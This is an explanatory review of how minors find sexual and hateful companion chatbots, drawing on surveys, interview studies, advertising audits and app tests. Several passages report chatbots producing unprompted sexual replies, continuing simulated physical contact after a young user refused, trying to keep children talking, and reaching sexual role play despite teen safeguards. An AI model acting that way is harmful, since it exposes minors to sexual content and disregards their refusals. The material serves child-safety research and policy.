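# Sexual and Hateful Companion Chatbots: How Minors Find Them, Who Makes Them and Which Safeguards Have Been Tried

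## Companion chatbots, user-made characters and how many minors use them

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that its maker presents as a friend, partner or character to talk with, rather than as a tool for tasks. Some apps, such as Replika, one of the older ones, offer each user a single companion. On other platforms, users write personas, known as user-made characters, and can publish them for everyone else to talk to. The best known of these platforms, Character.AI, opened to the public in 2022 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of five popular companion apps, cites a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025.

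Some user-made characters are sexual, racist or violent. Creators and platforms often mark such material NSFW ("not safe for work"), a label for sexual, violent or otherwise explicit content. The label both warns users and attracts them. Minors come across these characters, and some minors write them.

### From a character card to a published character

Users create a character by filling in a form. The result is a character card, which contains the name, picture, description, greeting and instructions that define the character. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people create on Character.AI, found that the site's form required only a name and a greeting. A user could enter the name "Old Bess" and a greeting in which a retired lighthouse keeper grumbles about the weather, and the character would be ready to chat.

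The platform already runs a large language model, software that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a conversation, so nobody has programmed or trained anything for Old Bess. The platform gives the model her card as a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages. Each time a user writes to Old Bess, the model receives the card, the recent conversation and the new message, and generates a reply that fits them. The same model may play a different character for another user a second later.

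Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for outside developers from the rival platform Chai, describes one model as the "engine" for about five million user-made characters. Each character consists of a name, a persona and a sample conversation. By default, the model can take in only 512 tokens of text at once (a token is a word or part of one). The persona always stays in that text but can fill no more than half of it, while the sample conversation is dropped as the real one grows. The model therefore still receives the creator's description of the character at the hundredth message, after the user's first messages have been dropped.

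*Character Cards as Community Evolved Persona Specification* describes the format that hobbyists developed for character cards, which stores the card's full text inside the character's portrait, an ordinary image file. Anyone who has the image can load the character into other software that reads the format, so a platform that deletes a character cannot remove copies that people have already saved.

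Platforms also help users find these characters. Character.AI made new characters public by default, and other users could find them by search or through a direct link. Much of the remaining exposure comes from recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, adverts, search suggestions or characters a user sees. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of young Character.AI users, mentions that the platform sent users emails from characters that were new to them. HiWaifu, one of the apps that Rauh and colleagues tested, shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters whenever the user closes a chat.

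Characters vary widely in popularity. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 Character.AI characters from 337,863 creators, or about 17 per creator. The median character had drawn 733 messages, while the median among the 1,468 most popular English-language characters was nearly 29 million. These figures count messages, not users. Most characters, including harmful ones, probably reach almost nobody. But characters are easy to make, so a creator can make 17 and still find an audience if only one becomes popular.

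Making a harmful character takes little effort or money. Its creator needs to write only a few sentences and no code, while the platform pays for the model and finds the users. The creator may well be a minor. Blake and colleagues analysed posts by 4,172 people in Character.AI's official community on Discord, a group-chat service, and found that half of the most engaged users were 13 to 17 and that 59% made their own characters. These users are enthusiasts, so the share who make characters is presumably lower among ordinary teenage users.

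Screening character cards catches some harmful characters but misses others. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that Character.AI ran a keyword filter on what creators typed, but they also found a character whose description identified it as someone sexually attracted to children. They reported the character, but it was still there several months later.

### Why nobody can rate a character in advance

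A character's replies depend on its card, the underlying model, everything the user has typed so far and usually some chance, since most chatbots pick their words partly at random. Two people can therefore open the same character and have conversations that deserve quite different ratings. A ratings board has no finished content to review before release, as it does with a film, which is the same for every viewer.

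Kieserman and colleagues state that the cards they read show what creators wanted, and that the characters may behave differently. The Reddit posts they collected support this. Some users complained that chats turned sexual without any prompting, even in innocent role play between a parent and a child. A larger group complained that the platform's filter interrupted scenes as mild as a cuddle. Some creators put disclaimers in their greetings saying they did not fully control the character. The company can also change the model or the filter at any time, which changes how millions of characters behave without anyone editing their cards.

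Checks therefore have to examine the conversation itself. One method is red-teaming, which means deliberately testing a system to find the harmful things it can be made to do. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, red-teamed several companion apps. Its testers easily reached sexual role play, including on Character.AI with the safeguards for teenagers switched on, according to Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*. Researchers also use test accounts, posing as a user of a given age to see what a service shows or says. Both methods show what can happen, but not how often. Platforms can also run a safety classifier, a model that labels messages as harmful or acceptable so that the service can block or redirect them. A classifier comes closest to rating the conversation, but it has to do so message by message, while the user waits.

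### Assistants, filtered platforms and explicit ones

Their makers market general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as products for getting things done. Character.AI was a filtered character platform, where anyone could write a character but the company tried to block sexual content in the replies. It accepted users from the age of 13 (16 in Europe) until November 2025, when it closed open-ended chat (conversation with a character without fixed choices or a set task) to everyone under 18. Other platforms, such as Chub AI and Muah AI, permit explicit chat, which is the main attraction of some of them.

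Platforms in this last group generally have terms of use that allow only adults. Enforcing that rule would require age assurance, meaning any method of verifying, estimating or inferring a user's age. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media's survey of American teenagers, Robb and Mann (2025) criticize companion platforms with an adults-only rule for relying on self-declared age, an age or birth date that the user types in and nobody checks.

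An adults-only rule is also a poor guide to what a service contains. In *Talking to machines*, a survey for Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) checked the terms of the products that children had named. Six companions were for adults only: Chai, Chub AI, Muah AI, Nomi, Ourdream.ai and Replika. So was Claude, a general assistant that people mostly use for work. Character.AI, which has millions of romantic and violent storylines, was not among the adults-only products.

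Children don't use chatbots only for their advertised purpose. Herbert and colleagues found that 10% of the children who had used an assistant had role-played with one, compared with 25% of those who had used a companion. The companion figure comes from a small group, but assistants have about ten times as many young users, so the percentages imply that several times as many Australian children have role-played with an assistant as with a companion. The two best-known surveys treat these children differently.

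### Why one survey found 72% and another 8%

| | Robb and Mann (United States) | Herbert and colleagues (Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 | 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 |
| Dates | 30 April to 14 May 2025 | 2 February to 4 March 2026 |
| Recruitment | 719 from a randomly recruited panel, 341 from an opt-in panel | Opt-in panel, through a parent |
| Had ever used a companion | 72% | 8% (assistants: 78%) |
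| More recent or regular use | 52% at least a few times a month | 4% in the past four weeks (assistants: 65%) |

The American teenagers first read a definition of AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", designed for conversations that feel personal and meaningful. The examples were Character.AI and Replika. Sites like ChatGPT or Claude could also count if people used them as companions, even though their makers may not have designed them for it. The definition excluded homework helpers, image generators and voice assistants that just answer questions. In effect, each teenager had to judge whether their own use of ChatGPT was companionship.

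The Australian children did not have to make that judgement. They picked the apps they had used from a list, and could add others, and the researchers then sorted the apps by how they were marketed. Companions were products sold mainly as a source of friendship, emotional support or romance, or as a cure for loneliness, while assistants were sold mainly as functional tools for tasks, organisation, education or learning. A child who told ChatGPT about quarrels at school would therefore count as an assistant user.

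Of the children, 70% had used ChatGPT, 20% Copilot, 20% Gemini and 14% Meta AI. As for companion chatbots, 5% had used Character.AI, 2% Anima AI and 2% Chai.

These definitions seem to account for most of the gap between 72% and 8%. A rough comparison of what young people do with chatbots gives much closer figures. In the Australian survey, 54% of the children who had used either kind of tool had used it for something personal, such as talking about their feelings, asking what to do in a difficult situation or just hanging out. That is about 43% of all the children surveyed. In the American survey, 33% of all teenagers picked at least one social use, such as friendship, emotional support, role play or romance, while 46% said they used or viewed companions as a tool or program. The personal and social categories don't match exactly, since the Australian one includes advice about physical health.

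Robb and Mann themselves warn that some respondents may have confused ordinary use of ChatGPT, such as for homework, with companionship, and that this may have inflated the results. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), the press release that announced the survey, omits this warning and calls companion use mainstream teen behaviour.

The Australian figure of 8% may instead be too low. Children joined the survey through a parent, and Herbert and colleagues suggest that some may have kept quiet about companions because they were hiding them at home. Only 43% of the parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% for assistants. Age explains little of the gap between the 8% and the 72%, since the companion figure rises only to 10% among Australians aged 13 to 17. The 8% is the better estimate for products built as companions, though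 it is probably a little low. The 72% is best read as an upper limit under a much looser definition of a companion.

### Exposure to sexual and hateful characters

Neither headline figure measures how many minors have encountered a sexual or hateful character. Both include teenagers who had one harmless chat with a cartoon character as well as those who spend every night in violent role play.

In the Australian survey, 20% of the 1,539 children who had used an assistant or a companion reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful interaction. Controlling behaviour was the most common kind (13%), and the most frequent example was a chatbot trying to keep the child talking (8%). Nine per cent had seen a chatbot make mean, offensive or unfair remarks about a group of people, most often girls or women. Six per cent had received harmful advice, and 6% said a chatbot had bullied them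 or treated them hatefully. Among teenagers, 7% had received nude or sexual images or taken part in sexual chat, but Herbert and colleagues could not tell whether they had asked for the sexual material. The survey did not ask children under 13 about sexual chat or pornography.

These answers cover chatbots of every kind, and roughly nine in ten of the children who answered had never used a companion. A hateful remark from ChatGPT and a character that somebody wrote to be racist would look the same in the data. In the American survey, 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, more than half of them only once or twice, but that question also didn't specify what the companion had said or done.

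eSafety, which has also sent legal notices to four companion companies to ask about their safeguards, has one figure that comes nearer to the explicit platforms. In its survey 2% of children had used a companion whose terms admit only adults. Applied to the roughly 2.5 million Australians aged 10 to 17, that would be about 50,000 children, though the estimate rests on around 40 respondents, and some of the apps they used are not mainly sexual.

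## Interviews with teenagers and parents: friends, Discord and TikTok

These surveys show how many children have used adults-only apps, but not how they first heard of them. Yu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) gave an early answer in *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI*. They were comparing what teenagers and parents thought about generative AI of every kind, but teenagers also told them about the adverts, friends and group chats that had led them to companion platforms.

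For the first part of the study, the researchers collected 712 posts and 8,533 comments on 9 April 2024 from Reddit, a website of public forums. Three of them read this material and kept only what teenagers seemed to have written about generative AI, judging by an age tag beside the username or by remarks about high school or parents. This left 181 items, about 2% of the total, and half of those came from one forum, r/teenagers. The AI forums that the researchers searched by name were about ChatGPT, OpenAI and the image generator Midjourney. They didn't include Character.AI's own forum, so the sample probably misses Character.AI's keenest young users.

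For the second part, the researchers interviewed seven teenagers aged 13 to 17 and 13 parents over Zoom between January and May 2024, for about an hour each. They recruited teenagers through a survey at a US public high school, and parents through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. Those parents could then invite their own children. Six of the seven teenagers were boys. According to the paper's table of participants, only three of the teenagers, all boys aged 13 to 15, had used companion platforms. All three had used Character.AI, and one had also used Chai.

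### How the teenagers heard of the apps

One of the three, a 14-year-old the paper calls P2, came across Character.AI through what he called an ad on TikTok. He clicked on it and tried the app.

It's unclear what P2 meant by an ad. A young woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults' relationships with AI companions, also described an advertisement on TikTok, but then explained that it was a user showing her conversation with her companion. Another participant found Character.AI through a TikTok clip of a girl chatting with a video-game character, and a third through a video in which the YouTuber Brittany Broski talked to a character of the American president. These participants were adults, so their accounts are little direct evidence about minors. But P2's ad could also have been a paid advert, a clip a company paid an influencer to make, or an ordinary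 user's post. A ban on advertising companions to children would stop paid adverts but not ordinary users' posts.

Yu and colleagues write that new and risky platforms advertise on TikTok and Discord and use game-streaming influencers to reach teenagers. They didn't collect any adverts themselves, but later auditors did.

Some teenagers found chatbots through friends. P9, a 15-year-old boy, decided he had to try Character.AI after seeing friends post on social media about what it could do. Other teenagers had recommended user-made characters to friends or received such recommendations. A direct link is enough to open a character on Character.AI, so a friend can send one that the platform's recommender system would never have shown.

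The fourth route was Discord. P14, also a 15-year-old boy, said an online friend had discovered Chai, which had few content restrictions, and had streamed a video chat with an AI to a Discord channel. Anyone watching such a stream can see the chatbot's replies without opening an account, entering a birth date or writing anything. P14 knew of Chai's reputation and called the app "basically a hotspot" for NSFW bots.

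Teenagers also used chatbots in group chats on Discord and Snapchat, where one person writes the prompts and everyone else sees the responses. In the mild example given in the interviews, a boy kept prompting a bot about spiders because another member of the group hated them. Someone could do the same with sexual or racist material, and some teenagers said that bots in group chats had left members feeling attacked. One Reddit user mentioned an AI dating club at school that had its own Discord server.

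Yu and colleagues conclude that peers and social media promoted NSFW chatbots to teenagers. P14's account supports the claim about peers. The evidence about social media is weaker, because the two teenagers they quote on it, P2 and P9, were talking about Character.AI, which tried to filter sexual content. Nobody in the interviews describes going straight from an advert to an explicit character.

### A boy's racist character

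Teenagers also made harmful material themselves. Most of the Reddit posts that Yu and colleagues classed as risky behaviour were by or about users who had bullied or tormented a chatbot, usually without remorse. The son of one interviewed family had created a racist character that made comments about Hitler, Anne Frank and similar subjects. He found it funny and showed it to his friends and even his parents. His parents said children do such things "because they're being stupid". They had told him not to do racist stuff, but said people in their town, which they described as 90% white, often used bad words without understanding the impact.

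That account is the only source for the story. Yu and colleagues don't give the boy's age, name the platform, or say whether he published the character for strangers or only showed it to people he knew. They also don't describe his character card or any of the replies in detail, so it is unclear how much of the racism he wrote and how much the model generated. The paper's introduction says that "some" teenagers create chatbots to spread harmful content, and its discussion attributes these reports to the teenagers themselves, but the results describe only this one boy, based on his parents' account.

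The story is still easy to believe, since a character is so easy to make. The Conversation's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) reports that Character.AI has more than 10 million characters and that many of their creators were young. This boy's parents knew about his character because he was proud of it and showed them. If he had shown it only to his friends, it's hard to see how his parents would have found out.

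*Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares its first and last authors with the interview study, includes a first-hand account of a similar case. One interviewee said they had built a chatbot impersonating Adolf Hitler "just for fun". The researchers don't give this person's age, and they recruited both teenagers aged 13 to 17 and adults aged 18 to 25, so the creator may not have been a minor. Both reported cases were apparently meant as jokes, and they don't show how common such characters are.

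The main result of the 2025 study is a taxonomy of 84 risks in six broad categories. Yu and colleagues built it from 30,305 Reddit posts and comments, 153 reports from two public databases of AI incidents, and 344 chat logs from 11 participants. It separates harm that a person intends from harm that a chatbot produces unasked. The Hitler chatbot falls under misuse and exploitation. The toxicity category covers unprompted sexual, insulting or threatening replies, several of which appear in the chat logs. In other logs, a character continued simulated physical contact after the young user had refused.

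The same character can behave differently with each user, so someone can share a sexual character with a friend without knowing it is sexual, and the friend can open it without looking for anything sexual.

The taxonomy is of little use, though, as a guide to how young people find characters. It doesn't show how often each risk came up, so readers can't tell common risks from rare ones. The researchers also dropped 108 incident reports that did not involve generative AI as such, including some about algorithmic recommendation. That was reasonable for a list of generative AI risks, but it removed incidents that could have shown how feeds expose young people to harmful material.

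### Quotations that don't match the table

The quotations in the 2024 interview study should be read with some care. P9 says he had to try Character.AI, but the table of participants lists only ChatGPT, Midjourney and a voice-cloning tool for him, though he may have meant to try it and never done so. According to the text, every teenager had used ChatGPT, but the table doesn't list it for P14. A mother's fear of fake nude images of her children is attributed to P5, whom the table lists as a 37-year-old man. One remark attributed to P7, a parent, repeats word for word a sentence that the researchers had written in their own voice shortly before, which is almost certainly an editing error.

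The accounts may not be independent. P9 and P14 both mention somebody who used a bot to send spider material to a friend who was afraid of spiders. The two participants are the same age and may well attend the same school. Perhaps they share a circle of friends and described the same incident, or perhaps one of the quotations has the wrong participant number. In either case, the friends' posts and the Discord stream could both come from a single group of boys.

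One truthful teenager is enough to establish that a route exists, so none of this makes the routes themselves doubtful. P2's account of TikTok and P14's account of Chai both fit the table. But interviews with only seven teenagers can't be used to rank the routes, and Yu and colleagues say they wanted to bring out emerging insights, not to generalise.

### Why parents missed these routes and controls did not close them

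The researchers attribute the parents' ignorance mainly to parents and children getting their information about AI from different places. Their table supports this, showing that all 13 parents had used ChatGPT, a few had tried image generators and one had used tools for schools, but none had used a companion platform. Most thought their children used ChatGPT or nothing at all. They worried that a chatbot might give sexual, violent or racist answers to a question, but weren't thinking of characters that other users had written to produce such content.

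Parents are unlikely to see the TikTok clips in their child's feed or the recommendations friends send in private chats. Most of the teenagers also said that their parents gave them no specific advice about using AI or warnings about its dangers, and tended to pass on interesting or positive news about it.

The interviews compare teenagers with parents, but the table doesn't show which of them belonged to the same family. Herbert and colleagues surveyed parents and children from the same households and found that fewer than half the parents of companion users knew their child used one. That finding is better evidence of the gap between what teenagers do and what their parents know.

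Most of the parents used the controls built into their children's devices, such as Apple's Family Sharing, Google Family Link or Microsoft Family Safety. These can limit screen time in any app and restrict what a child downloads or sees in the device's own browser and app store, but they can't filter or monitor conversations inside another company's app. A parent who has heard of Character.AI can block it or limit it to half an hour a day, but can't block only its sexual characters. Yu and colleagues add that teenagers often reach new platforms through a web browser, bypassing the app store where many of these controls operate.

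P14's family may be an example. According to the text, the family had set up a child account that blocked apps with mature ratings, but P14 had still used Chai. The researchers don't explain how. Because of the numbering problem, this could be a different family.

A few of the more technically minded parents went further and set their routers to block whole categories of website, which works on every device but only while it is connected to the home Wi-Fi. One mother, P20, bought her child a Bark Phone, which scans texts, emails and apps for signs of danger and alerts the parent. It flagged a message in which her daughter mentioned taking a painkiller for a headache. Parents said they can get so many alerts like this that they overlook the serious ones.

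Other parents read their children's chat histories or had the children use the parent's account. This can show them what a character said, if they know which platform to open and the child hasn't altered or deleted the conversation. It also takes time, and children feel it invades their privacy. Neither method would have revealed the Discord stream, because the conversation was in someone else's account.

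Yu and colleagues propose a filter that lets parents set how much a chatbot may say about a sensitive topic and gradually learns from their choices. This might help on a platform the family has chosen together, but not with an app the parent has never heard of, and companies that run explicit platforms have little reason to build it. P2, the boy who had clicked on the TikTok ad, suggested the simpler step of restricting Character.AI and similar apps and leaving ChatGPT alone.

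### What parents and teenagers post on Reddit

Two years later, *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, using posts from January 2023 to mid-July 2026 in two Reddit forums for teenagers and six for parents. The researchers found 1,489 posts about young people's use of AI companions in the teenagers' forums and only 139 in the parents'. They checked a language model's labels against those of human coders on a sample of 100 posts, then used the model to label every post.

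| Share of posts that | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
|---|---|---|
| Name a companion platform | 49% | 24% |
| Discuss romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Raise sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Raise attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Discuss use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can see from outside the conversation. A parent can notice that a child is up at two in the morning with a phone, and an explicit message stands out when a parent reads the log. A chat about a quarrel with a friend doesn't attract attention in either way, so parents seldom write about emotional support.

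This fits the earlier interviews. Parents were vague about products and often wrote only "AI" or "bots", and some couldn't tell whether their child had been talking to a chatbot or a person. The exception was PolyBuzz, a companion app. Among posts that named any platform, it appeared in 11% of the parents' and 2% of the teenagers'. Nearly all of these parents were describing how they had discovered their child's use. That is only seven posts, but it suggests that parents typically learn the name of such an app when something goes wrong. Chai, the app from P14's Discord channel, appeared in nine of the teenagers' posts and none of the parents'.

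Parents' next steps also resembled those described in the interviews. In 39% of the parents' posts, they restricted access, for example by deleting the app, and in 37% they supervised, mostly by reading chat logs. One parent knew that their daughter was deleting the chats. Only four posts, nearly all about young children, described a parent using a chatbot together with the child.

The most striking figure in the table, 47% against 6%, doesn't measure how much sexual content teenagers encounter. Parents tend to post on these forums because they have discovered something alarming, as Berkane and colleagues acknowledge. The teenagers' percentages are probably diluted, because the researchers kept any post that mentioned a companion product, even a complaint that the app was down, and teenagers name such products about twice as often as parents. Attitudes also contribute to the gap. A quarter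 of the teenagers' posts discussed romantic or sexual use, but most teenagers didn't describe it as a risk, so the two groups differ much more on whether it is a problem than on what happens.

Some teenagers complained, including one who wrote that every sweet romance they tried to act out soon turned sexual. The 2025 chat logs also contain sexual replies that users had not prompted.

Berkane and colleagues' 20 labels cover types of use, risks, benefits and parents' responses, but not how a young person found the app. The posts may well contain that information, since some users mention how they came across Character.AI, but nobody has yet counted how often each route appears.

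### Surveys have not settled how minors find the apps

No large survey appears to have reported where minors first heard of companion apps. Herbert and colleagues asked children why they used assistants and companions, and 55% of users gave entertainment, relaxation or curiosity as a reason, but the survey's key findings include no figures on how children found these tools. Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026), a summary of a youth survey by an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, reports that 67% of respondents had used AI chatbots or companions. It describes what they discussed, including sexual health and frightening experiences online, but not who or what introduced them to the tools.

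The answer options would need careful wording. If they were only "advert", "friend" and "social media", the replies would be ambiguous from anyone who, like P9, had seen a friend's post on social media, or who called another user's clip an ad. The question would also have to distinguish the first visit to a platform from the first encounter with a sexual or hateful character, which may come months later and by another route.

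## Adverts and search suggestions on social media

Yu and colleagues interviewed a boy who found Character.AI through a TikTok "ad". Social networks can lead minors to companion chatbots through several kinds of content, and the table shows what determines who sees each kind and where the network could take age into account.

| Route | What decides who sees it | Where the network could use age |
|---|---|---|
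| Paid advert | The audience the advertiser asks for, and the network's guess at who will respond | When it approves the advert and picks the audience |
| Influencer's paid promotion | What each user has watched, liked and saved | In the feed, if it knows that the video promotes an adult app |
| Ordinary user's clip of a chat | What each user has watched, liked and saved | In the feed, if it recognises the app or the content as adult |
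| Search suggestion | Probably other people's searches, plus the user's own history once there is one | Before the suggestion appears |

All of these checks depend on the network knowing the user's age, which is often self-declared. The app can check the user's age again after they click through.

### Paid adverts and unlabelled promotion on TikTok

In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) measured how much the birth date entered for a TikTok account changes the advertising it receives. In December 2025 they ran automated test accounts in pairs, one registered as aged 16 or 17 and the other as 20 or 21. Each pair shared an interest in beauty, fitness or gaming, and all the accounts connected through Germany. On the first day, each account searched for its topic and then watched, liked and saved matching videos. For the next ten days it spent an hour a day on TikTok's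 main feed, engaging with videos on its topic and skipping the rest. An AI model then classified the 7,095 videos that had appeared, labelling 1,346 as advertising. It agreed with human checkers about 90% of the time.

Two of the three minors saw almost no paid adverts. In fitness, the adult received 301 and the minor none. In gaming, the adult received just over 200 and the minor seven. In beauty, the minor received 21 and the adult six. TikTok seems to withhold most paid adverts from users who give an age under 18. A 14-year-old who entered an adult's birth date would presumably see the adverts shown to adults.

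The minors' accounts still received plenty of promotion, most of it unlabelled. Solarova and colleagues counted 223 videos that appeared to be selling something, for instance with a discount code, but carried no label. *What do children see on TikTok?*, a summary by KInIT, the Slovak institute that ran the audit, reports that such videos made up 84% of the advertising the minors' accounts received, compared with about 51% for the adults. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) forbids platforms to target adverts at minors by profiling them. But it counts something as an advert only if the platform is paid to promote it, so the ban doesn't apply when a company pays the influencer instead.

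About nine in ten of the unlabelled videos matched the minor's interest, which Solarova and colleagues treat as strong profiling. The rest of the feed may match that interest at least as closely, since an account that likes only beauty videos will get more of them, whether or not somebody paid for them. The same process could lead a teenager who watches clips of character chats to promotions for companion apps, but none of the test accounts had an interest in chatbots, so the audit doesn't show how often this happens.

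Some companies also produce large numbers of videos that look like ordinary posts. Indicator's *Crying girls will make you rich* describes companies that recruit between a handful and dozens of creators and pay them to post hundreds or thousands of videos and slideshows from new accounts. American rules require the creators to disclose the payment in the post itself, but many of these campaigns are deceptive. Viewers often cannot tell whether anyone paid for a clip like those that led participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* to companion apps. An age limit on labelled promotion alone would therefore miss many paid videos. To cover them, the network would have to restrict any video that promotes an adult app, whether or not it is labelled.

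### The Global Witness test of TikTok's search bar

In 2025 testers from the campaign group Global Witness set up seven TikTok accounts in the UK, posing as 13-year-olds, the youngest users TikTok accepts. They used factory-reset phones with no search history and turned on restricted mode, which TikTok says limits exposure to material such as "sexually suggestive content". According to the BBC's *TikTok recommends porn to children, says report*, they gave false birth dates, and TikTok asked for no other proof of age.

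TikTok's search page suggests terms under the heading "you may like" before the user has typed anything. Nicolaci da Costa's CNN article *TikTok searches pushed 13-year-olds toward pornographic content, report says* reported that three of the seven test accounts received sexual suggestions the first time the tester clicked into the search bar. According to Global Witness, all seven reached pornography "just a small number of clicks after setting up the account". The suggested terms led to videos of women exposing themselves and, at the most extreme, to explicit pornographic films.

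Global Witness had come across the problem in April 2025 during other research. It told TikTok, which said it had taken immediate action. In late July and early August the group tested four more accounts and again found sexual search suggestions. By then, new rules under Britain's Online Safety Act required platforms to use "highly effective age assurance" to keep children away from pornography. Mark Stephens, a media lawyer quoted in the group's report, called the findings a "clear breach" of the act.

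After Global Witness published its findings in October, TikTok said it had investigated at once, removed videos that broke its rules and improved its search suggestions. The company also said that it had more than 50 features to protect teenagers and that it removed nine in ten rule-breaking videos before anyone saw them.

The test measured sexual content in general, not chatbots. Neither the BBC nor CNN mentions a suggestion or advert for a companion app. A search bar that leads new users to pornography could also lead them to sexual chatbots, but checking this would require a separate test that counts how many suggestions name such apps or lead to promotions for them.

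Stricter proof of age would not have fixed the problem, because every account already had a stated age of 13 and restricted mode turned on. TikTok either didn't apply that information to search suggestions or applied it badly. The phones had no search history, so the suggestions probably reflected what other people were searching for. Global Witness also saw comments from real users who were puzzled by sexual suggestions. TikTok could offer minors only terms it has screened, or turn suggestions off for them.

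The testers did only what a curious child would do, but seven accounts are too few to show how many real 13-year-olds get such suggestions. A similar test in May 2026 suggests that TikTok's improvements didn't cover every subject. According to People vs Big Tech's *TikTok's parental controls fail to protect children*, new restricted-mode accounts for 13-year-olds still received search suggestions promoting self-harm, eating disorders and suicide.

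### Counting adverts for AI girlfriends

Paid adverts are easier to count because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a searchable library of them. The largest count of adverts for sexual companions dates from 2024, when the magazine *Wired* found more than 29,000 adverts for explicit "AI girlfriend" apps in the library, according to Fox Business' *Ads on Facebook, Instagram for explicit 'AI girlfriends' prompt Meta crackdown*. Movieguide's *Thousands of Ads for ‘Explicit AI Girlfriends’ Circulate on Meta, Report Finds* reports that at least 19,000 of them contained the term NSFW.

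Meta's rules already banned such adverts. They prohibited nudity, people in explicit or suggestive positions, and "overly suggestive or sexually provocative" activities. Meta had also said that these rules applied to AI-generated material, according to DailyAI's *Social media platforms rife with sexual AI-generated adverts*. Quartz reported that a Meta spokesperson told *Wired* the company was removing the adverts that broke its rules.

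A later check, Indicator's *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta*, found more than 2,000 rule-breaking adverts for AI girlfriend apps and sites, some with AI-generated videos of sex acts. It also found over 1,000 adverts for nudifiers, tools that produce fake nude or sexual images of real people. Most of the adverts had appeared after June 2025, when Meta announced new technology for detecting adverts for nudifiers. Meta removed the adverts Indicator had flagged and disabled the accounts behind them.

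The drop from 29,000 to 2,000 doesn't show that Meta had solved most of the problem, because two newsrooms made the counts separately and neither figure is a full total. The library is also incomplete. It keeps past adverts that ran in the European Union or Britain, but only certain categories of those that ran elsewhere, a limit that the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* mentions. An advert shown only to Americans may therefore leave no public record once it ends.

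Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* reports that in 2026 researchers found almost 150 adverts on Meta for companions made to look like "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't". Linky AI, a companion app with more than 10 million downloads from Google's app store, advertised girlfriends on Meta that could resemble "a friend, colleague, or ex". A teenager could take such adverts as an invitation to make a sexual chatbot of a classmate.

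There is less evidence about paid adverts on TikTok. Copyleaks, a company that makes software for detecting AI-generated content, found more than 50 sexually suggestive adverts for AI apps there between December 2025 and February 2026. The adverts promoted deepfake apps, not companion apps, and drew tens of thousands of views, according to ThreatCluster's *TikTok Hosts Ads for AI Apps Enabling Nonconsensual Deepfakes*. TikTok removed them after a reporter alerted the company. Copyleaks counted only the adverts it happened to find, and their number is tiny compared with the more than 9.5 million adverts of all kinds that TikTok removed in the third quarter of 2025, a figure reported in Business Insider's *TikTok ran ads for AI apps that let users undress strangers* (2026).

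The fuller counts from 2026 cover adverts for nudifiers rather than companions, but they show how Meta's enforcement works. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* counted 11,336 adverts since February. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and left 1,616 untouched, but the adverts still reached millions of users. Even with a high removal rate, many people can see adverts that run before Meta removes them.

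In a letter to Meta published by the Office of Senator Wyden (2026), American senators cite a further finding by the research group AI Forensics, which linked a network of 444 apps to more than 84,000 adverts on Meta since January 2026. Some of the apps hid their sexual functions from people who opened them directly but showed them to people who arrived through a Facebook or Instagram advert. If companion apps did the same, app store reviewers could give them a mild age rating without seeing what a teenager would see after clicking on an advert.

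### What British regulators have banned

Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on individual adverts, so its decisions show what kinds of adverts appear but not how often. In August 2025 it banned two adverts for an AI friend app called Dialogue, one on social media and one inside a mobile game, where children without a social media account can also see adverts. *Policing AI characters* (2025), an item on Melon Farmers, a British website about censorship, reports that one of the ASA's objections was that the character could look under age.

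In 2026 the ASA also ruled against a paid TikTok advert for SoulTalk, an app that offered round-the-clock chat "about whatever you want". Gordons LLP's *ASA ruling on mobile app* (2026) reports that the advert sexualised and objectified women. The app's publisher never replied to the ASA.

In another case, a Facebook advert for Candy AI, seen in May 2026, invited users to create a "perfect AI girlfriend" and control her. The company argued that the advert contained no sexualised imagery, but the ASA found that it objectified women and promoted a harmful stereotype. The ASA told the company, which had already taken the advert down, not to run it again in that form.

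That complaint was about sexism, not minors, but it shows the limits of a rule that covers only an advert's pictures, since a fairly tame advert can still lead to a sexual chatbot. To keep such adverts away from minors, a network would have to check what the app offers and classify the advert accordingly.

### What happens after the click

In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) tested what new users encounter inside companion apps. They identified 489 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores. In December 2025, one of the researchers tested 30 of the apps: the ten most reviewed, ten from the rest of the top tenth, and ten from the remainder.

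Of the 30 apps, 24 had an adult rating in the stores, but five of those, all outside the ten most reviewed, never asked users to confirm their age. Apps that did ask used methods such as having users state that they were over 18 or type their birth date, both of which are easy to fake. Character.AI and Jupi AI offered optional checks by outside companies using a face scan or photo and an identity document.

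Most apps that checked users' ages did so at the start, but a teenager could start a conversation on Chai before meeting any age check. On an iPhone, a character not set up to be sexual tried to send explicit material after the tester had written only "Hi", and the app then asked for confirmation of age. On Android, the same thing happened at the fifth message, which did ask for something sexual.

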